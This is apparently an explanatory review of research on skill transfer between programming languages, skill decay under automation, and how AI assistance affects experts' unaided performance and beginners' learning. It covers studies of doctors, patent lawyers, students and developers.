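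Python and R, two languages that scientists use to analyse data, show both kinds of transfer. Suppose a table called `df` has a column of scores, and an analyst wants only the rows with a score above zero. In Python, using the Pandas library, the command is `df[df.Score > 0]`. In R, it is `df[df$Score > 0, ]`. The punctuation differs, but both commands test every row against a condition and keep the rows that pass. Someone who understands this in one language only has to learn how to write it in the other.

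Suppose `scores` is a list of the numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. In Python, `scores[1:3]` gives 20 and 30, because positions start at 0 and the selection stops just before position 3. In R, it gives 10, 20 and 30, because positions start at 1 and the selection includes position 3. The average of the selected numbers is 25 in Python and 20 in R. The code is valid in both languages, so a programmer who confuses the two rules gets no error message.

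Shrestha, Barik and Parnin (2018), in *It's Like Python But*, tested a tool that teaches R by comparing it with Python. It marks what a Python programmer can reuse, what is new and what looks familiar but behaves differently. None of the 20 graduate students could pick out the correct way to select the first row of a table in R before the lesson, but all of them could afterwards. The session lasted no more than an hour. The students thought aloud as they worked, and about two-thirds of their remarks about transfer were about how R differed from Python or from what they expected.

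The students' quick progress resembles what Bransford and Schwartz called preparation for future learning. But the lesson covered the same points as the test, and the study included no one who had never programmed, so it cannot show how much knowing Python helped the students. They also made little progress on a question about which of several similar commands fails to select a particular column, with correct answers rising only from zero to one.

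### Directing AI in an unfamiliar language

Suppose a scientist who knows Python but not R has an AI write an analysis in R. Much of what the scientist knows should still be useful. They can decide what the analysis has to do, break it into steps, and ask whether the program removed faulty measurements before or after it calculated the average. They know programs often go wrong at the first or last item of a list. They can also run the code on four numbers whose average they worked out by hand, a check that works in any language.

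A scientist who knows Python is much less reliable when reading code in the new language line by line. If the AI correctly writes `scores[1:3]` to select the first three scores, the scientist may think it has skipped one and wrongly change it. If the AI makes the same mistake that a Python programmer would, the line will look right to them. Confidence from the first language makes both errors more likely, since someone who had never programmed would know that they could not read the line.

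Similarly, a French speaker checking an AI's Spanish translation could probably tell what the text was about and notice a missing paragraph, but might accept a wrong word because it looks like a French one.

Someone who has never learned any programming language has less to carry over. They may know enough about the subject to reject an impossible result, such as a negative weight, but they have no experience of how programs fail. Reasoning well in other areas will not give them that experience, just as years of Latin did not teach students the Spanish prepositions they were missing. The Python programmer may be able to close the gap fairly easily, because they mainly need to learn where R differs from what they expect. An AI could list those differences, but the scientist should test them by running the code. The students learning R were similarly reluctant to accept an explanation until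 they could run the code themselves.

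## Do trained people lose a skill once a machine does the task?

People's skill at a task usually fades once they hand it to a machine, because practising other tasks does little to preserve the skill. How quickly it fades depends on the kind of task, how well they had learned it and how much of the work they still do. Psychologists have mostly studied people who stopped practising altogether, but people who delegate usually still watch the machine, check its output or do some of the work by hand.

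### How unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned something and then gone without practice. Within a day of the end of training, scores had fallen by 0.1 standard deviations, and after more than a year they had fallen by 1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that long a gap would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

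Cognitive skills faded more than physical ones, and performance declined more on tasks that demand accuracy than on tasks that demand speed. After ten years without practice, people can usually still ride a bicycle, but they may well leave out a step when restarting a pump. One likely reason is that each wobble on a bicycle prompts the next correction, while finishing one step of a procedure may not remind people of the next.

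Checking a scientific analysis is cognitive work in which accuracy matters more than speed, and skills of that kind fade fast. But a working scientist would probably lose much less than 1.4 standard deviations in a year. The studies generally tested people soon after they first learned a skill, whereas experienced scientists have years of overlearning, which slows decay. Scientists who delegate also still get some practice, if only from reading the AI's output.

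People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a founder of the experimental study of memory, measured this on himself in *Memory* (1885). He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and timed how long he took to learn them again. He expressed the result as savings:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn.

If a list took 15 minutes to learn and 10 minutes to relearn the next day, the savings are 33%. Ebbinghaus found about that much after one day and about 21% after a month. He often could not recite a list when he came back to it, but he relearned it faster, so he had clearly kept some of it. The usual explanation is that people lose the ability to recall knowledge before they lose the knowledge itself, and a little practice restores access to it.

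So a poor score on an unaided test does not prove that a skill is permanently lost. The Anthropic engineer who expected withered skills to return when needed may well be right. But relearning takes time, and people have to notice that they need it. A scientist who must decide today whether an AI's result is sound has to rely on their current skill.

### Leaving people the hard cases

Automation can weaken skills and also make them matter more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mostly about industrial plant operators.

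Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator's job becomes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Suppose an operator used to make a thousand adjustments a month, ten of them difficult, and a control system now makes the 990 easy ones. The operator learned how the plant behaves by making the easy adjustments, and needs that knowledge to make the difficult ones.

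Taking over is also hard because an operator who has only been watching has to work out during the emergency what the plant has been doing for the past hour. Someone who had been running it by hand would already know, and could guess what it would do next. Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge pointed to experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. People also cannot check each decision as it happens if the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than they do.

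Bainbridge also saw that early experience with automation could mislead. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they had skills that the next generation would have no chance to develop. A company might conclude from their success that the arrangement was safe, when that success depended on training the company no longer provided.

Bainbridge suggested short periods of manual control during each shift, or practice on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at handling failures.

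Bainbridge did not measure how much skill operators lose. If the loss is small, or if failures are rare and do little harm, a company may reasonably accept the loss. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human involvement. They contend that extended use degrades the abilities people need to oversee the agents. This is a position paper, and much of the research it draws on concerns fatigue and over-trust, which can make people check poorly even if their skill is intact.

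### Pilots, drivers and schoolchildren

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument because they are highly trained and their aircraft have long flown mostly on autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation they could use, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

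The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. This matches the finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

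The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these cognitive tasks. That suggests pilots may be able to keep the skill by following what the automation does and thinking ahead of it. But the evidence is weak, because the study was small and had no record of how well the same pilots had done years earlier, and less skilled pilots may let their minds wander more.

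Satellite navigation takes over thinking of a similar kind. In *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later, they retested 13 of the drivers, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime. The heavy users did not think they had a poor sense of direction to begin with, which counts against the idea that they used it because they got lost easily. But people can misjudge their own sense of direction, and 13 people are too few to settle whether satellite navigation caused the decline.

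Calculators did less harm than many teachers feared. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside traditional lessons generally became a little better at pencil-and-paper mathematics than pupils taught without them. In fourth grade (ages nine to ten), however, sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (2003) covered 54 studies and found no harm to mathematical skills, even when pupils took tests without a calculator.

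These pupils were still learning, so the calculator studies provide little evidence about how adults lose skills they already have. The pupils also kept doing sums by hand in ordinary lessons, so the reassuring result applies to a tool used in addition to practice. It provides much less evidence about a tool that replaces practice for years.

The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied a group of accountants whose tasks were closer to fully automated. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, they had spent more than a decade using an automated accounting system that did not use AI. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

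### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

Researchers can look for this kind of loss in experts by studying doctors who use AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that using these systems raises the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, by about 8 percentage points.

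Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how the same doctors perform when the AI is off. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

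Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so for 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

The doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and they found six cancers before and eight after. So the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a real change in how many the doctors found.

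As in any before-and-after comparison, something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and symptoms did not shrink the effect. The unadjusted odds of finding an adenoma after the AI arrived were about 0.73 times what they had been, and Budzyń and colleagues' adjusted figure was 0.69. The adjustment has limits, however, because the researchers did not know why doctors had referred 35% of the patients in the first period and 40% in the second.

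The doctors may also have been busier. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from afterwards (648 without AI and 734 with it), even without the first 100 at each centre. If the same doctors did that many more procedures in about the same time, they may have been tired or hurried. The extra patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had weakened the doctors' skills.

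A comparison with similar centres that did not adopt AI would have helped. If detection had fallen there too, the season, the patients or the workload would have been a more likely explanation than AI.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had never stopped working unaided, and almost half of the colonoscopies the study counted after the AI arrived were done without it. Each doctor did only about 39 of the 734 colonoscopies with AI, after doing thousands without it. Skills practised for decades and still used every week do not normally decline by a fifth in three months.

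A change in attention could happen that fast. A doctor who gets used to a system that marks growths may search the screen less actively, even when the system is off. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggested that doctors can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI. Inattention and forgetting can both lead to missed growths, but an inattentive doctor may only need a reason to concentrate, while one who has forgotten the skill needs retraining.

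In June 2026, almost a year after the study appeared, its co-author Yuichi Mori said more studies were still needed to confirm the effect.

### Lawyers who reviewed better without AI

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial that studied patent lawyers for three months. A patent lawyer describes an invention and writes "claims", sentences that define what the patent protects. A badly chosen word can make a patent too narrow to be useful or too broad to survive in court, and learning to choose well takes years of supervised practice.

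The Korean-language summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026) describes the experiment's design. The 133 patent lawyers worked at 11 American firms that regularly handle patents for Google. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them an AI writing tool called InFlow and left 43 without it. InFlow could rewrite a passage on request, insert new text, comment on a draft from an editor's or expert's point of view, and look for inconsistencies.

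Both groups wrote two test drafts, and the AI group could use the tool for these. The lawyers also reviewed a patent draft containing many errors, all without AI. They had to correct it and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Lawyers at another firm marked all the work without knowing who had used AI.

| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (control group, AI group) | Advantage of the AI group (standard deviations) |
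|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft, after about 10 days | AI group | 35, 70 | 0.34 |
| Write a harder draft, after about 90 days | AI group | 31, 67 | 0.38 |
| Review a flawed draft, after about 90 days | Nobody | 29, 62 | 0.32 |

The last figure comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on AI and work. Using the tool for three months had made the lawyers better at reviewing a patent without it.

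The benefit differed with experience. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than similar lawyers in the control group. Less experienced lawyers had gained the most when writing with AI but showed no average gain without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that juniors in the AI group had more strong scores and more weak ones than those in the control group. In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

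According to Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Autor and colleagues read the split as a sign that AI helped some juniors learn faster and did the learning work for others. In other words, some juniors made complement use of the tool and others made substitute use. That is plausible, but the result for juniors rests on very few people. Only 24 juniors finished the unaided review, and only seven of them were in the control group. If scores vary equally in both groups, the margin of error for the difference between them is roughly

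1.96 × √(1/7 + 1/17) ≈ 0.9 standard deviations.

That result is consistent with a true gain as large as the seniors' or an equally large loss. Seven people can also easily all score near the middle by luck, which would make the AI group look unusually spread out. The seniors' result is firmer, with 22 lawyers in the control group and 45 in the AI group, but the same calculation still gives a margin of about 0.5. An analysis that allowed for differences between firms could narrow these margins. Even so, the trial gives only weak evidence that AI affects juniors and seniors differently.

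About 67% of the lawyers in the control group and 69% of those in the AI group completed the unaided review, so dropout probably does not explain the result.

The unaided test also measured one particular skill, since all the lawyers reviewed a draft written by an AI. The AI group had just spent three months working with AI-written text, so part of their advantage may be near transfer from practice at spotting the kinds of mistakes that AI makes. The AI group was never asked to write a patent without the tool, so they could have become worse at drafting even as they became better at reviewing. Senior lawyers may have benefited more because reviewing is close to the work they already do.

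Both groups could take an optional course on the basics of AI, but only the AI group got material on how to use InFlow and a collection of prompts for writing patents. If that material drew attention to what makes a good patent, the lawyers may have learned something from it that they did not learn from the tool.

Google, which had an interest in the outcome, supplied the tool, paid for the study and employed Autor's six co-authors. Autor's trial registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), states that the AI group was to be twice the size of the control group partly to meet Google's goals for gaining users. Random assignment and blind marking limit how much these interests could have affected the scores. The registration also describes a plan for up to 350 participants and a reviewing task in both rounds of testing. If the lawyers had also done an early review without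 AI, the researchers could have measured how much each lawyer improved, which would have made the results from the small groups more informative.

### Why the two results differ

Unaided performance seems to have fallen among the doctors and risen among the lawyers. Both groups included very experienced people and were exposed to AI for about three months. If only one result is right, the lawyers' is more likely, because random assignment makes the season, the workload or the clients an unlikely explanation. But both could be right, because the tools did different things.

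The colonoscopy system marks spots, and the doctor decides whether each one is a growth. A doctor who waits for the marks gets less practice at searching, which they need to do when the system is off. The lawyers' tool produces text that somebody has to read, judge and correct, so a lawyer who uses it carefully practises reviewing, which is the skill the unaided test measured. On this account, people keep or improve the skills they still have to use with a tool and may lose the ones it takes over, so the results from the two professions are consistent.

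The tests also measured different things. The lawyers knew they were doing an exercise, and the researchers paid them by the hour, so their scores show roughly what they could do when they tried. The doctors' figures come from ordinary working days and show what they actually did. People can keep an ability but stop using it fully. In one experiment Yao describes, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool put in less effort, deferred to it and stopped improving.

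Call centre staff who had used an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers also kept an advantage without it. During outages, they handled chats faster than they had before getting the assistant. They may have learned from the suggestions, although ordinary job experience over the same months could explain some of the improvement.

Together, these results show that experts who work with AI do not always become worse without it within a few months. They may still lose the particular skills a tool takes over, and the evidence from pilots and accountants suggests that this does happen over longer periods. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that three months is too short to establish effects over a career. Experts might gain from learning to work with a new tool in the first few weeks, but any loss from giving up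 practice might take years to show.

This suggests that a scientist who closely reads and corrects an AI's analyses may get better at reviewing them, but may still lose the ability to write one. There is little reason to expect a scientist who accepts analyses after a quick look to keep either skill, because they practise neither.

### Would the skill come back?

Neither study tested whether the doctors or lawyers would change again after a period without AI. The doctors' records end in March 2022, about three months after the AI was introduced. The lawyers took their last test at the end of their time with the tool. The control group could then start using it too, so a later test would have had no proper comparison group.

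A test of recovery would take AI away from experienced users for several weeks and measure their unaided work at the start, during and at the end. It would also need a comparison group that had never used the tool, because people may improve for other reasons. The speed of any recovery would help to show what had gone wrong:

- If people had only stopped paying full attention, they should recover within days, once they know that no machine will point out what they miss.
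- If they had forgotten how to do the work, they should need practice, but less of it than they needed the first time.
- If they had never learned it, they should take about as long as any other beginner.

In the colonoscopy study, doctors worked without AI on some days throughout the second period, and their detection rate on those days was still lower than before. If the AI caused the fall, occasional days without it were not enough to undo the effect. A longer break might do more. Telling doctors how many growths they find without AI might also help, because doctors who do not know their rate has fallen have no reason to search harder.

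## Do beginners still learn a skill when AI does the practice?

The trial of patent lawyers included too few juniors to show whether beginners still learn a skill when AI does the practice. Three other randomised studies tested this more directly, one in school mathematics, one with an unfamiliar programming library, and one in fractions and reading.

The studies used OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, all older and weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The model's age matters most in the mathematics study, because GPT-4 got many of the answers wrong.

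### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a secondary school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades.

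The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice:

- **No AI:** students used their textbooks and notes.
- **Open chatbot:** students could also ask GPT-4 anything about the current problem, much as they would with ChatGPT.
- **Guided tutor:** students used the same model with longer instructions, which included the correct solution and common mistakes. The instructions told it to ask for the student's work and give hints, but never the full solution.

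*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the scores behind the headline percentages. Students without AI averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam. The open chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points (48%), and the tutor by 36 points (127%). On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 5.4 points (17%) lower than students without AI. The tutor group scored only 0.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

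The harm was smaller than the 17% suggests. Students' scores varied widely, so the 5.4-point loss is only about 0.2 standard deviations, and the plausible range is about 1 to 10 points. A simpler comparison that the researchers planned in advance put the loss at 3.5 points. But even a small loss is notable after students used the chatbot for only part of a single lesson.

The tutor clearly improved students' performance in practice without helping them learn more. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than students who had only a textbook, although they thought they had. Students in the open-chatbot group did not think they had learned less or done worse than the others.

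### Misled by wrong answers, or copying them?

Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 each of 57 practice problems ten times, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students might therefore have done badly on the exam because the chatbot taught them wrong methods. If so, newer models that rarely make such mistakes would do less harm.

To test whether GPT-4's wrong methods had misled the students, Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem to its practice version. If they had, the open-chatbot group should have lost most on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to solve with faulty reasoning, but there was no sign of this. GPT-4's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although students who were following the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The researchers concluded that students were mostly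 copying.

The chat records support this. Students using the open chatbot most often began by asking for the answer or repeating the question. By the fourth session, students using the tutor most often began with their own attempt at an answer.

Copying from an accurate chatbot may not do the same harm. The same analysis estimates that, on problems GPT-4 always got right, the open chatbot raised practice scores about as much as the tutor did, so its smaller overall gain came largely from copied mistakes. The estimated exam loss on those problems was 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so there may have been no loss. Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

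Alp Sungu, who co-wrote the study, also stressed its limits in an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). The team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions, in one school, at a time when chatbots were new.

### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had coded for at least seven years, so most were beginners only at Trio.

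The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program kept running. The other was to fetch a set of records and handle any that were missing. Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could.

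All the developers then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find faults in code, work out what code does and explain the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because punctuation mistakes are easy to fix with a quick search. They concentrated on the skills a person needs to check AI-written code, which makes this study more relevant to supervision than most.

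The AI group scored 0.738 standard deviations lower. With only 26 people in each group, the plausible range is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults and smallest on questions about reading code, though the researchers had not planned this breakdown.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, though the difference could be due to chance. The average may understate the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

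Shen and Tamkin describe the gap in quiz scores as 17%, the same figure as in the Turkish study, but theirs is a difference in percentage points, while the Turkish figure is a relative fall. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, so the AI group scored about 25% lower in relative terms (17/67). The Turkish students' scores fell from about 32 points to 27, a gap of 5 percentage points.

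Even the 17-point figure may be slightly too high. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's chart shows the group without AI at about 65%. On either set of figures, the AI group scored roughly a quarter lower.

In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the comparison group used AI despite being told not to. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. For the main study, the researchers recruited people through a different website and checked recordings of their screens.

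### Six ways of using one assistant

Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns of working with the assistant.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
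| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas, and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three patterns averaged about 69%, close to the average for people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%.

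Thinking about the code seems to have mattered more for quiz scores than producing it. The two highest scorers let the AI write the code, just as the delegators did, but then asked questions about it until they understood it. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it in.

But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores. A developer who already understood similar libraries could ask good conceptual questions and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Developers who were confused from the start might keep asking the AI to fix their code and then score badly because of that confusion, which would explain why the people who relied on AI debugging were the slowest as well as the lowest scorers. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes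 from two people.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some developers to ask the assistant only conceptual questions and others to ask it only for code. If the gap between 69% and 33% comes from how people use the assistant, much of it should reappear between these two groups.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

The largest of the three studies measured both whether people kept trying and whether they answered correctly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Each experiment took about 15 minutes. People worked through a series of problems, and about half of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the same three test problems alone.

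Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the solution to each practice problem, so a person could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct answers, so they treated skipping as a sign that a person was less willing to keep trying.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI, no AI) | Test problems solved (AI, no AI) | Test problems skipped (AI, no AI) | Effect on problems solved (d) |
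|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% | −0.45 |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% | −0.20 |
| 3. Reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment has a serious flaw. To remove people who could not do fractions at all, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. The researchers kept 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 without it. This removed the weakest people from the comparison group but left most of them in the AI group.

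The exclusions could account for the whole result. If we assume that everyone the researchers excluded would have failed all three test problems, both groups solved about 55% of the problems. That assumption is extreme, because some of those people had only failed an attention check, but the first experiment is still weak evidence on its own.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the problem. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them or failed an attention check. This time they kept 88% of the AI group and 87% of the comparison group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away before the test, so that both groups lost a source of help.

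With these repairs, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Chance would rarely produce a 6-point gap, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.36 standard deviations. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily be due to chance.

The loss in the second experiment was 0.2 standard deviations, about the same as with the open chatbot in Turkey. GPT-5 had the right answers, so wrong answers cannot explain this loss. An accurate assistant can also leave people worse at a task than if they had practised alone.

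The reading experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond arithmetic. People read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether competitive video gaming is a sport, and chose how one author would reply to the other. Those who had practised with AI solved fewer test questions and skipped more. The effect looks larger than in the second fractions experiment, but the study had only 168 people, and the plausible range for the effect (0.11 to 0.73) includes 0.2.

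### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Main use of the AI | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, with no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

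On the face of it, asking for answers does harm, while asking for hints does not. The four groups scored about the same on the three easy problems at the start, which suggests that they began with similar skill.

The results of people who did not use the AI cast doubt on this reading. They practised alone, like the comparison group, so they should have scored about the same, but they solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems. People who turn down answers from an AI are probably keener than average, or better at fractions in ways that three easy problems could not reveal. The comparison group must have included similar people, but they could not be identified because they had no AI to refuse. People who ask for hints may be keener too, so part of the gap between 65% and 76% may come from differences that existed before anyone used the AI.

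Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer to controlling how people used AI. Their experiment varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. These comparisons have the same weakness, because people still decided whether to ask. Comparing everyone offered help at a lower cost with everyone offered it at a higher cost would avoid it.

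### Missed practice and lost persistence

One explanation for why people might learn less when AI helps them is that they get less practice, especially at making mistakes and working out what went wrong. In the Trio experiment, the typical developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical developer with AI.

Fixing some of those errors taught participants concepts that the quiz tested. For example, `await trio.sleep(1)` makes a Trio program pause for a second. If a programmer leaves out `await`, the program does not pause, and Python displays a warning that something was never awaited. To fix this, the programmer has to work out that `trio.sleep(1)` only sets up the pause and that `await` makes it happen. Someone who pastes in correct code does not have to learn this.

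This would explain why the gap was largest on questions about finding faults. But Shen and Tamkin did not control how many errors people ran into, so the link between errors and learning is an inference.

The other explanation is that people become less willing to persist. Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. After an AI has solved several problems in seconds, spending two minutes solving one alone may feel unreasonably slow. And people who always have help never find out what they can do without it, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. The experiments tested neither idea, and the evidence that people become less persistent is itself mixed. Skipping clearly rose in the reading experiment and in the first fractions experiment, which was flawed, but not in the second fractions experiment.

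Giving up can also look like lost skill, because the researchers counted skipped problems as unsolved. In the second fractions experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. That gap is about four points, so skipping may account for some of the six-point gap across all problems.

People who have lost patience but not skill may only need a reason to try, as may doctors who stop concentrating fully. Researchers could test this by paying for correct answers, which should shrink the gap if lost patience is the cause.

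The Turkish students had a reason to try, since the exam counted towards their grades, and the open-chatbot group reported spending as long on it as the students without AI. That group's lower scores therefore look more like a result of missed practice than of lost patience. The adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments had probably learned fractions years earlier and gained nothing from a correct answer, so lost patience could explain more of their result.

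Losing persistence could also do wider damage than missing practice at one skill. Skills carry over only weakly between dissimilar tasks, so missing practice at fractions should mainly harm a person's skill with fractions. But someone who has become less willing to struggle might give up sooner on everything, including research, where people are often stuck for weeks. The experiments tested people only on the kind of task they had just done with AI, so they cannot show whether this happens.

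### What short experiments leave open

These studies tested people within minutes, on tasks very close to the ones they had practised. One of the three test problems in both fractions experiments was identical to a practice problem. The Turkish study lasted a term, but each exam tested what students had practised in the same session, so the 17% loss did not build up over months. Tsipursky warns against extending that figure to all of education. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the three studies do not establish lasting skill loss or prove that people did worse because they were less engaged.

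A few other experiments had conflicting results. Fan cites one with 120 people, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later, which suggests the harm can last. But Fan also cites one in which access to AI raised unaided scores, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites one that detected neither harm nor benefit.

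In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game in which they tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Players with AI finished with about 27 discs on average, compared with about 22 for players without it. The AI group had no reliable advantage once the AI was removed, and those who had done best with it tended to do worse alone.

Over years, small losses could add up, especially in subjects such as mathematics where each topic depends on earlier ones. They could also fade if people notice what they cannot do and go back to learn it. The developers who used AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and a few said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. The Turkish students did not notice any loss, so they had no reason to catch up.

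*Faster Completion, Less Learning* provides the closest evidence on years of AI use. It analysed records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on by hand on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade (ages ten to eleven).

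The college students took as long as ever on word problems when someone supervised them in person, which suggests that they saved time elsewhere by using AI rather than by getting faster at the problems.

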